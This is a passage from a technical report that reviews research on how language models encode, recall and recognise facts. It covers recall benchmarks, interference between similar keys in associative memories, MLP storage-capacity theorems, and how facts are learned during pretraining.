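| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The researchers conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly everything in the test and that recall is now the bottleneck. Larger Gemma models were better at both storing and recalling facts. Between the smallest and largest, the share of encoded facts that the model failed to recall fell from 91% to 41%. The researchers say that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, since the last column rises from 13% to 32% between the same two models, but that comparison is misleading because the small model has so few encoded facts to fail on.

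Rare facts were harder to recall, even among those the models had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 answered them for 74% of its encoded facts, compared with 82.9% for direct questions.

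Wording made no statistically significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This counts against the strongest version of the view, at least for facts in Wikipedia, many of which probably appear in the training data in several wordings. Rare facts appear fewer times and in fewer wordings, and the test can't separate these two effects.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed pages and 11 for the most-viewed. It reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

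Improved recall through thinking is the best evidence for this view, because thinking without a search tool adds no outside information. If thinking reliably leads to the right answer, the weights must already have contained the fact or others that point to it. In models trained to think, thinking produced the right answer for 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't otherwise recall, but for less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

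The researchers consider whether thinking just produces a wider range of answers, some of them right by luck. In the models trained to think, right answers became more consistent, which luck would not explain. In the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, right answers became less consistent, so luck may partly explain that result.

Inference from other facts is harder to rule out. The questions don't require several steps, but a model could still narrow down the options by recalling related facts. A model that hasn't encoded a fact probably knows less about the subject, so inference would also recover fewer unencoded facts than encoded ones. For a reversed question, a model that thinks can list likely bands and check the bassist of each, which requires only the forward fact.

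### What "encoded" leaves open

Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and its results were independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four of the other questions only 66% of the time. Real results for one fact are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller. But requiring answers in both directions matters a good deal. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 83% of its encoded facts, but both the direct and the reverse questions for only about 65%.

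The encoding tests also run in only one direction. This is a limitation because Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models do not store each fact once in a form they can read either way. Training models to fill in missing names partly or fully removed the reversal curse, but only if that training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question asked for. When it never hid that name, accuracy dropped to 0%.

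They then compared the models' internal states for 20 facts and their reversals. The two directions of a fact were far apart, and no simple shift led from one to the other. Some distance was inevitable because the two states have to produce different answers. But in the left-to-right model, the states for other facts about the same subject were closer, even though those facts also had different answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them. If this also holds for large models, some of the reversed questions in WikiProfile concern entries that training never created, and the WikiProfile researchers are counting those missing entries as stored but hard to reach.

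Recall may also depend on how separate an encoded fact is from similar facts. A passage of 100 words gives the model a much more distinctive query than a short question. In the earlier example of a memory matrix, two facts about Lyon together outscored Paris. If a fuller context reduced each Lyon fact's overlap with the query from 0.7 to 0.3, Lyon would score only 0.6 against 1 for Paris, and the model would answer correctly.

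Interference between similar facts therefore also predicts the pattern WikiProfile found, in which models recall a fact in its original context but fail on the bare question. The result fits both the view that keys are too specific and the view that they are too alike. One way to distinguish these views would be to check whether the wrong answers tend to belong to similar facts.

### Recognising an answer

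Models do much better on reversed questions when they can choose from four options. For nine of the 13 models in WikiProfile, reversed multiple-choice questions were even easier than direct ones. The researchers infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to produce it. However, the options put the correct name in the prompt, so the model may be able to check that name against the forward fact. This would also explain why Berglund and colleagues, who gave their models only the description, found no sign of the reverse association in the models' probabilities.

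Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked more closely at the difference between producing and recognising answers. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models, with ten sentences per fact, and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to judge whether a stated answer was true before they could produce it. The training loss could fall steadily while this gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly.

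A similar gap appears in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether given scores were true, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because guessing gets 50% on the second task and almost nothing on the first. If GPT-5.4 had known some of the scores and guessed at random on the rest, it would have needed to know 68% of them to average 84%, which is still 18 percentage points more than it recalled.

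Recognition can succeed on less information than recall. A model that has stored only who won a game can reject any score that gives the win to the other side. Or suppose the right answer to a question scores higher than 900 of 1,000 alternatives. The model will get the open question wrong, because 100 alternatives score higher, but the right answer will beat three alternatives picked at random 73% of the time. WikiProfile uses wrong options that resemble the right one, so the advantage there should be smaller. Partial information of this kind is stored in some sense, but it isn't a complete fact that is just hard to retrieve.

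Two other results from Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognition depends partly on familiarity. After they retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true. Commercial models were worse at rejecting a false chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

### Facts rare enough to be missing

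The 95–98% figure depends on which facts are tested. WikiProfile was designed to use facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that it could measure even small models. Even its least-viewed pages come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data. The result therefore doesn't rule out large gaps elsewhere, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues had in mind.

Davidson and colleagues looked for such gaps using closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models did best on the prices, which writers discuss most, and on recent years. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce the right answer nor recognise it. As coverage increased, they began to recognise the right answer before they could recall it. They never became reliable at both for the lottery numbers of any year. When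 a model cannot even recognise the right answer, the simplest explanation is that it never stored the fact.

More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how many of these answers the models could produce, which seems to conflict with the large gains from thinking in WikiProfile. However, WikiProfile compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues varied the amount. The facts tested were also different. A model recalling a band's bassist can write down the other members, the city and the year, and one of these may bring back the name. It has far fewer such cues for a lottery number.

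## Does similarity between facts limit how many can be stored?

A model may fail to store a fact because the fact appears too rarely in the training text, or because it resembles too many other facts. More training text would help with the first problem but may not help with the second. Zahn and colleagues provide the starkest evidence that similarity limits storage. They built a memory with 147,456 weights that was already failing with five facts.

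### A memory that collapses

The memory is a single matrix of 384 by 384 numbers. Zahn and colleagues wrote all the facts to one template, "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?", and used a small embedding model to turn each into a key of 384 numbers. The keys had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70. To store a fact with key $k$ and value $v$, they changed the matrix by the rule

$$M \leftarrow 0.99\,M + 0.1\,v k^{T}$$

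This rule is additive, meaning it adds the same grid of numbers whatever the matrix already holds. The factor 0.1 applies equally to every fact, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The factor 0.99 makes older facts fade. To recall a fact, they multiplied the matrix by its key and chose the stored value closest to the result. The table gives their averages over five trials, and the last two columns follow from the first two.

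| Facts stored | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| 75 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1 |

Fading can't be the main cause, because the oldest of five facts has lost only 4% of its strength. The memory seems instead to give nearly the same answer to every question, which would explain why the number of right answers (last column) stays at one or two however many facts the matrix holds.

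The arithmetic of interference shows how this could happen. If every pair of keys has a cosine of $\rho$, and one ignores fading, a query for fact $j$ returns

$$M k_j = (1-\rho)\,v_j + \rho \sum_i v_i$$

The first part is the right answer. The second is the sum of all the stored values, which is the same for every question. With 75 facts and $\rho$ at 0.7, the second part is so much larger than the first that every question gets the same answer, the stored value closest to the sum.

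Besides overlapping keys, this collapse requires some answers to overlap more than others or occur more often. If the answers were all different and orthogonal, the sum would favour none of them, and the right answer would keep a margin of 0.3 over every other answer.

The average cosine is also a crude measure of how crowded the keys are. For $F$ keys of length 1, the average key $\bar{k}$ satisfies

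$$|\bar{k}|^2 = \frac{1 + (F-1)\rho}{F}$$

With 75 facts and an average cosine of 0.71, the squared length of the average key is also 0.71. Subtracting the average key from every key would bring the average overlap to just below zero. Groups of very similar keys, such as questions about the same person, could still overlap. But much of the density in this experiment may come from a single direction that all the keys share. Zahn and colleagues didn't test what happens without that direction.

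They also tested a modern Hopfield network, a memory that keeps every key separate, on facts from Wikipedia. The network weights each stored fact by $e^{\beta c}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the fact's key and the query, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. Attention treats the tokens in a prompt in much the same way. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that attention keeps a growing list of keys and values and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

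With $\beta$ at 8, the highest setting tested, accuracy fell from 97% with 100 facts to 10.5% with 1,000 and zero with 5,000. Picking the closest key still gave the right fact 67% of the time with 5,000 facts. The choice of $\beta$ probably explains much of this difference. A perfect match gets a weight of $e^8$, about 3,000, while 5,000 other facts with an average cosine of 0.10 get a combined weight of about 11,000. If $\beta$ were 20, the perfect match would get about 485 million and the others about 37,000 combined.

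### Recalling the same keys exactly

Zahn and colleagues call the limit geometric and say that no engineering can get around it. A small example, made up for this report, shows that the limit depends heavily on how a system writes its facts.

Suppose a memory stores the workplaces of three people. Each person's key is a vector of length 1, and every pair of keys has a cosine similarity of 0.8. The first two people work in Lyon and the third works in Paris, and the vectors for the two cities are orthogonal. If the memory adds the facts together, a query about the third person gives Paris a score of 1 and Lyon a score of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the memory returns the wrong city.

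A least-squares store instead uses the matrix that minimises the total squared difference between what each key returns and what it should return. Here the difference can be zero, because the keys are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). The matrix that achieves this stores the third person's city not under $k_3$ but under

$$q_3 = 3.46\,k_3 - 1.54\,k_1 - 1.54\,k_2$$

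This vector has a dot product of 1 with $k_3$ and 0 with the other two keys. The first two facts get vectors that match their own keys in the same way, and the memory recalls all three facts exactly. The keys overlap as much as before, but the weights now separate them, so pattern separation doesn't require dissimilar embeddings.

The price is sensitivity to noise. The table of cosines between the keys is

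$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.8\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.8&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The large one reflects what the keys have in common and the small ones reflect how they differ. To tell the facts apart, the matrix has to magnify the small differences, and it magnifies any error in the query along with them. If the three people worked in three different cities with orthogonal vectors of length 1, an error in the query could grow by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 2.2. With orthogonal keys, the factor would be 1.

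By the same reasoning, a least-squares matrix of the same size would recall all 75 facts in the collapse experiment from exact queries, unless one of the 75 keys happened to be an exact weighted sum of others. Zahn and colleagues compared their additive matrix with search and lookup tables, but not with a least-squares matrix.

Similarity would still increase noise. If all the keys have the same cosine $c$ with each other, the noise factor is $1/\sqrt{1-c}$, which is 1.8 at a cosine of 0.7 but 5 at 0.96. Zahn and colleagues measured a density of 0.96 among sentences such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210", on which their additive memory scored 13.3% with ten facts and 0.02% with 10,000. With 384 dimensions, at most 384 keys can be linearly independent, so a matrix of this size could not reproduce 10,000 arbitrary values exactly, however it was written.

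### Correcting errors over repeated passes

A system doesn't have to solve the least-squares problem all at once. The delta rule approaches the solution one fact at a time:

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,(v - Mk)\,k^{T}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the right value and what the matrix currently returns, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the matrix already returns the right value, this rule changes nothing, whereas the additive rule would write the fact again.

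The table follows the three-workplace example with $\eta = 1$. Each entry is the right city's score minus the wrong city's, so a negative number is a mistake.

| Method | Person 1 (Lyon) | Person 2 (Lyon) | Person 3 (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Delta rule, one pass | −0.41 | −0.57 | 1.00 |
| Delta rule, two passes | 0.17 | −0.18 | 1.00 |
| Delta rule, three passes | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
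| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one pass, the memory recalls only the last fact it wrote, because correcting the third fact damaged the first two. After two more passes it recalls all three, and further passes bring all three margins to 1. This supports a narrower version of the claim by Zahn and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with systems that write facts while running. If such a system sees each fact only once, correcting errors may not be enough to store them all.

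The number of passes the delta rule needs depends on the same eigenvalues as the noise does. If the system averages its corrections over all $F$ facts before each update, every update multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda/F$. In the example, the memory at first learns what the three keys have in common 13 times faster than what distinguishes them. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar order in small transformers, whose internal states clustered by shared features early in training and moved apart later.

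Irie and Gershman describe a family of recent sequence models that use a matrix of this kind as short-term memory. Many of these models update the matrix by different rules, so results for the additive rule don't necessarily hold for the others.

Pretraining resembles the delta rule more than the additive one. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent produces the additive matrix, on a simple loss that rewards each key for matching its value. Pretraining takes many steps, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the difference between the actual next token and the model's predicted probabilities. If the model already predicts "Paris" with near certainty, training on the sentence barely changes the weights. However, a fact that appears only once in the training data gets only one correction.

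### Why random overlap costs so little

Nichani and colleagues prove that even the additive rule can store a very large number of facts if the keys overlap at random. Their keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. With high probability, the additive matrix gives every key its right answer as long as

$$d^2 \gtrsim F \cdot \text{polylog}(F)$$

where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. A matrix with $d^2$ weights can therefore store close to $d^2$ facts. Only $d$ keys can be orthogonal to each other, so insisting on orthogonal keys would reduce the capacity to $d$. With 1,000 dimensions, that is the difference between 1,000 facts and something approaching a million, before the logarithmic factors.

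The extra room comes from errors cancelling out. When the memory looks up one fact, every other fact adds the product of two cosines to a wrong answer's score, one between keys and one between answers. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each product is around $1/d$. The products are as often negative as positive, so $F$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{F}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, and the interference doesn't reach that level until $F$ is near $d^2$.

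Superposition means storing more items than a memory has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. A memory with no interference between items would therefore waste most of its capacity.

The theorem assumes that no two facts have the same answer, which isn't true of real facts. If half of all the facts had the answer London, their contributions to London's score would depend only on the cosines between keys. These cosines are around $1/\sqrt{d}$ rather than $1/d$, so the contributions would add up to a wrong answer once $F$ reached about $2d$. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a matrix can fall as low as $d$ when answers repeat. Their construction for a full transformer layer handles repeated answers better. It adds a nonlinear stage whose width must be at least the number of facts that share the most common answer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

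Random keys also interfere with each other less than clustered keys do. Errors cancel only when positive and negative overlaps are equally common, but keys with an average cosine of 0.7 overlap almost entirely in one direction. Suppose all the keys have a cosine of 0.7 with each other and the answers are random. The interference is then around $0.7\sqrt{F/d}$, while the right answer leads by 0.3. With 384 dimensions, the two are equal at about 70 facts, and mistakes start well before that because the right answer must score higher than dozens of others. The comparable figure for random keys is $d^2$, or 147,456. Clustering alone accounts for most of the difference between the theorem and the collapse experiment, so the two are compatible.

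A nonlinear layer can reduce the overlap between keys before the memory adds anything up. Nichani and colleagues construct such a layer, which in effect raises each cosine to a power. As with the kernel methods of Farné and colleagues, squaring nearly removes the small overlaps between random keys. It shrinks the overlap between similar keys less, since 0.8 only falls to 0.64. In the example of the three workplaces, Lyon would still outscore Paris by 1.28 to 1. Putting Paris ahead would take the fourth power, which lowers Lyon's score to 0.82.

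### The cost of clustered keys and answers

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to keys and answers in any arrangement. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and earlier studies located much of a model's factual knowledge there. A Hebbian memory is additive.

The title refers to a theorem that any MLP of the usual kind is exactly equal to an additive memory once its internal features are whitened, meaning rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for almost any set of inputs, whether or not the MLP has learned anything about them. The theorem therefore reveals little about how a trained model stores facts, and the paper's bound on the margin is more informative.

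They build an MLP directly instead of training it. Its first stage multiplies pairs of random projections of the key, which approximately squares the cosines between keys. Its second stage is an additive memory. For random keys and answers, the smallest margin over all $F$ facts satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \geq 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the width of the MLP, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ is a constant. The MLP has on the order of $md$ parameters, so it needs about $F\log F$ of them to keep the margin positive. No method can do much better, because $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers contain $F\log_2 F$ bits of information.

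For other arrangements, the bound becomes

$$\gamma_{\min} \geq C\,S - P\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

$S$ is the strength of the signal, which falls when the right answer's vector is close to another's. $P$ is the product of three penalties for different kinds of crowding, each of which is around 1 for random vectors:

- The key penalty measures how much the most crowded key overlaps with all the others, after the first stage of the MLP.
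- The answer penalty measures how much the other answers overlap with the difference between the right answer and its closest rival.
- The alignment penalty measures whether the facts that a query wrongly activates are also the ones whose answers are easiest to confuse with the right one.

The alignment penalty explains why similar keys do more harm when the answers are also similar. Questions about France have similar keys, and their answers tend to be French cities, so the errors add up. Questions about people with similar names may also have similar keys, but the people's birthdays are unrelated, so the interference partly cancels.

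Requiring a positive margin gives the number of parameters $W$ that the construction needs:

$$W = \Theta\!\left(\frac{P^2}{S^2}\,F\log F\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides grow at the same rate. If one penalty doubles, the MLP needs four times as many parameters, and if all three double, it needs 64 times as many.

This suggests that similarity reduces capacity without setting a hard limit, but the key penalty can itself grow with the width of the MLP. If every pair of keys has a cosine of 0.7, the key penalty is about $0.7^2\sqrt{m} = 0.49\sqrt{m}$. The $\sqrt{m}$ cancels the one in the bound, so making the MLP wider doesn't help, and capacity is again roughly proportional to $d$. Zahn and colleagues are therefore right that a bigger additive memory wouldn't solve the problem for keys that all share a strong common direction.

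Whitening gets around it. Garcia and colleagues show that, among all rescalings with the same average signal, whitening minimises an upper limit on key crowding. In practice they compute the second stage by least squares with a small penalty on large weights, which is the same remedy as in the example of the three workplaces.

Their experiments support the theory, though the clustering was fairly mild. They stretched random vectors along one direction and found that every method, including MLPs trained by gradient descent, could store fewer facts with a given number of parameters. Whitening helped more with stretched vectors than with random ones, and the additive version without whitening had difficulty matching the $F \log F$ rate. The stretching put only about 5% to 9% of a typical vector's squared length along the common direction. The vectors' average cosine stayed near zero because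 some pointed one way along that direction and some pointed the other way.

In separate tests with 128 facts and stronger stretching, the bound tracked the measured margins closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.95).

### Which kind of similarity matters

The July 2026 paper takes its subtitle from one that several of the same researchers had published in December 2025. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, use a different construction and reach a rather different conclusion about keys. Their MLP first turns each key into a short code for its answer, then expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. The number of parameters it needs is

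$$W = \Theta\!\left(\frac{F\log F}{D^{2}}\right)$$

when there are as many possible answers as facts. $D$ is what they call decodability. For each answer, one looks for the output vector that separates it best from its closest rival, and $D$ is the separation for the worst-placed answer, on a scale that ignores the lengths of the vectors.

This formula does not depend on how similar the keys are. The first stage solves a system of linear equations that has an exact solution for all but a vanishingly small set of possible keys, and this holds for near-duplicates too. In the later construction, crowded keys require more parameters because the MLP adds facts together and has to keep the interference small. The two results are consistent. If queries always match the stored keys exactly, clustered keys need not require extra parameters, but separating them makes the memory more sensitive to noise.

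Similar answers are more of a problem, but cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much. Dugan and colleagues give the example of two answer vectors that point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other. Their cosine similarity is 1, yet a model can distinguish them perfectly. The longer one scores higher when the model's output points in their shared direction, and the shorter one scores higher when the output points in the opposite direction.

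They then measured how large an MLP had to be to store a fixed number of facts with different sets of answer vectors. Decodability explained over 97% of the variation in size for both constructed and trained MLPs. The largest cosine between any two answer vectors explained about 44% for constructed MLPs and 10% for trained ones. It is therefore risky to assume that a model will struggle to store two facts because their embeddings have high cosine similarity.

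Whitening the answer vectors shrank the constructed MLPs by a factor of up to 32. This is a best case, because Dugan and colleagues made the vectors hard to decode by distorting random ones in a way that whitening exactly undoes.

### When the query is noisy

Exact queries are unrealistic inside a transformer because the key that reaches the MLP comes from attention, which mixes in some information from the other words in the prompt. Garcia and colleagues tested this effect with a task in which a one-layer transformer had to find a key among meaningless tokens and return its value. More meaningless tokens produced noisier queries. As they widened the MLP, it could answer every exact query before the whole transformer could answer every question. The transformer answered every question only once the smallest margin was well above zero.

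Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stored per parameter and how well a transformer could use the MLP. Whitened MLPs stored more facts per parameter, but they were harder to use because small changes in their input could cause large changes in their output. The noise factor of 2.2 in the small example is the same effect on a smaller scale.

If the same happens in large models, unusual wording could shift the key enough that the model fails to retrieve a fact stored with a small margin. This is another way crowding could make encoded facts hard to recall.

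Garcia and colleagues also trained an MLP to link 16,384 books to their authors, using two different losses. With the cross-entropy loss, which only requires the right author to get the highest score, the MLP was 100% accurate by itself but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. With a loss that required the MLP to reproduce the author's whole vector, the transformer's accuracy was 99.8%. This bears on the claim that prediction and storage are opposed, because it shows that a loss designed for prediction can produce less robust storage than one designed for reproduction. However, they trained the MLP separately on exact keys. In pretraining, the MLP learns from the noisy keys that attention supplies, so the cross-entropy loss penalises margins too small to survive the noise.

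### Overlap and the amount of training

The capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies how much training data a one-layer transformer needs. Each example is a sequence of $L$ random tokens, one of which is marked, and the model must learn to attend to the marked token and to give the answer that goes with it. The embeddings are random, so they overlap more when they have fewer dimensions.

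They analyse just three steps of gradient descent. For the simpler of their two models, with $F$ facts and $N$ training examples, the number of parameters in the matrix that stores the answers must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{F,\; \frac{F^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}$$

The first term is the capacity limit from Nichani and colleagues. The second comes from having to learn the facts from examples. A model with few dimensions can compensate with more examples, and doubling their number divides the second term by about 2.5. For short sequences this term is small, and the model can reach its full capacity with little more than one example per fact. In long sequences, the overlap between the marked token and all the others makes it harder for the model to identify what it should attend to.

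Experiments agreed fairly well with the theory. When the sequences grew in proportion to the number of facts, $F$, and there was little more than one example per fact, ten times as many facts required about 105 times as many parameters. When the number of examples grew as $F^{1.5}$, the same increase in facts required about 26 times as many parameters.

Repeated training removes some of this disadvantage. When Vural and colleagues trained the model with a standard optimiser for 16 passes over the same data, its capacity came close to the best possible. They also prove that a broad class of learning methods needs more examples when embeddings overlap more, although this lower bound is looser than their formula for how many examples are sufficient. One source of error in their analysis is that the average token embedding isn't zero, so the embeddings share a direction. This interferes with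 learning as well as storage, but they suggest a normalisation layer could correct it.

Their embeddings overlap at random, so they don't show how much harder clustered facts are to learn. Clustered facts could be much harder, because the delta rule is slowest to learn the differences between similar keys.

### How large is the penalty in a real model?

Nearly all of these results concern constructed MLPs or transformers with a single layer, but Garcia and colleagues ran one test with vectors from a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B. They fed it text from Wikipedia and recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in the 14th of its 28 layers for 500,000 tokens. They then picked pairs of inputs and outputs at random, treated them as keys and answers, and built new MLPs to store them.

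The margin bound still fitted well with up to 128 pairs. In a second test, with 512 to 16,384 pairs, the number of parameters a whitened MLP needed grew at about the predicted rate of $F\log F$. Real internal states are therefore far enough apart for the theory to hold.

But this growth rate doesn't show how large the penalties are, since a constant penalty of 100 would give a curve of the same shape. Pairs from random tokens are also an easy case, because they rarely include two questions as similar as those asking for the capitals of two neighbouring countries. Nor do they show which facts Qwen3 has stored. Measuring the penalties for similar facts in Qwen3 would require finding the keys the model uses for them and comparing these with its keys for unrelated facts.

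The earlier capacity measurements provide some indirect evidence that similar wording does not greatly reduce how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies that resembled each other closely in wording, and Basareh and colleagues used random triples that did not, yet both teams measured about 2 bits per parameter. If similar wording greatly reduced capacity, the figure for the biographies should have been much lower. However, the two teams measured capacity differently, so the match may be partly a coincidence. The names in the biographies were also random, which makes the people easier to tell apart than, say, members of one family.

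## How pretraining separates facts and how they end up arranged

Weights that keep similar facts apart exist, but training has to find them from a random start. In most experiments that track facts through training, a model first learns what answers to a kind of question look like, and only later learns which answer belongs to which subject.

### The typical answer comes first

Nichani and colleagues prove this for a model simple enough to analyse. Each prompt contains a subject, a relation and some meaningless tokens, and the model must give the answer. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model passes through a stage in which its probabilities are close to

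$$p(a \mid r) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid r)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(s,r)]$$

where $a^*(s,r)$ is the right answer for subject $s$ and relation $r$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. At this stage the model ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it names a random capital. With more training the loss goes to zero, and every subject gets its own answer.

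The experiment used 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers per relation. The loss started at about 3.5, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then plateaued at about 2.1, the value for guessing among the eight that fit the relation, before falling to zero. Each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in a sixteenth, so the model gets four times as much training on each relation as on each subject. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so this plateau is more common than the proof guarantees.

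In the theorem and this experiment, all token embeddings are orthogonal, so the embeddings for France and Spain don't overlap. The model still answers Madrid as readily as Paris because it has not yet learned to use the subject, although the mistake alone might suggest that the two keys are similar.

### What forms during the plateau

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found the same order in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies so that the name and the type of detail always come before the detail, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The loss on "Shanghai" then measures recall. For each person, they tested the model on sentence patterns left out of that person's training biographies, so it could not succeed by reciting sentences it had seen.

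They compared this loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If people were equally likely to be born in any of 200 cities, the baseline for birthplaces would be log 200, or about 5.3. The model reached the baseline very quickly and stayed there for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Since everyone appeared equally often, the model needed roughly the same number of biographies per person to leave the plateau, however many people there were.

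To recall a fact, such a model needs an early attention layer to gather the parts of the name at the last name token, and a late one to carry the relevant detail from there to where the model has to produce it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model builds the late part during the plateau. Until that part works, errors in predicting "Shanghai" mostly change how the model processes the other words, and the layers that should store the fact get little useful signal.

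In one experiment, researchers saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models from scratch, each using one saved set throughout. Models given patterns from after the original model's plateau had no plateau themselves. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, because at that point the model attends to the type of detail and neglects the name. Learning the typical answer therefore temporarily interfered with learning the specific answer for each name.

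Uneven data shortens the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th most common person appear with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and the plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common of 10,000 people appears about 630 times as often as the rarest. The model can learn how to look people up from the common ones and then apply this to everyone else, but it learns the rare people more slowly because they appear less often. Training on a subset of the people first and then on everyone equally avoided much of this slowdown, and the model ended up with more knowledge than under any fixed distribution the researchers tried.

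As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. The best response to an unknown name would have been the typical answers, which the model had learned by the start of the plateau. Its confidence was lower for unknown people than for known ones, so it still gave some indication that a name was unknown. But this indication is weaker than in the account of calibrated guessing, where a model spreads its probability evenly over a stranger's possible birthdays. An unknown name may activate what the model has stored under similar names, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

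### Gains and losses after each exposure

In large models, the evidence comes from adding invented facts to real pretraining data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo, an open model, from three checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). They inserted 120 passages on subjects such as the government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

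Every exposure immediately raised the probability of the right answer, and the gain then faded as training moved on to other text. The increase was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase and smallest for questions that combined several sentences. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

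so each doubling of the time costs about the same share of the original gain. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase, but they usually faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two had raised the probabilities by similar amounts. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. Checkpoints from later in training did not gain more than earlier ones.

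Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a learnability threshold, a limit on how far apart a fact's appearances in training can be. If the fact comes up again before the gain from its last appearance has vanished, the gains add up until the model can produce the answer. The model never learns a fact that appears at longer intervals, however long training lasts. This would explain why models do badly on rare facts without relying on similarity between facts. When the batch size (the number of sequences per update) was cut from 2,048 to 128, gains were estimated to vanish completely dozens of times sooner, so the threshold depends heavily on how developers train the model.

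The threshold is less certain than the fading because it comes from extending the fitted line to zero. If the relationship is a true power law, as Chang and colleagues call it, it would approach zero without reaching it, so even widely spaced exposures would slowly add up. They suggest that the threshold may depend on how many similar facts the training data contain. They did not test this, though doing so would directly test the clustering view.

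A model's ability to use what it has stored can change much faster. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of two recent open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. In one test, they gave the model simple sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, then a sum that broke the pattern. The largest OLMo 3 model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge, stayed stable.

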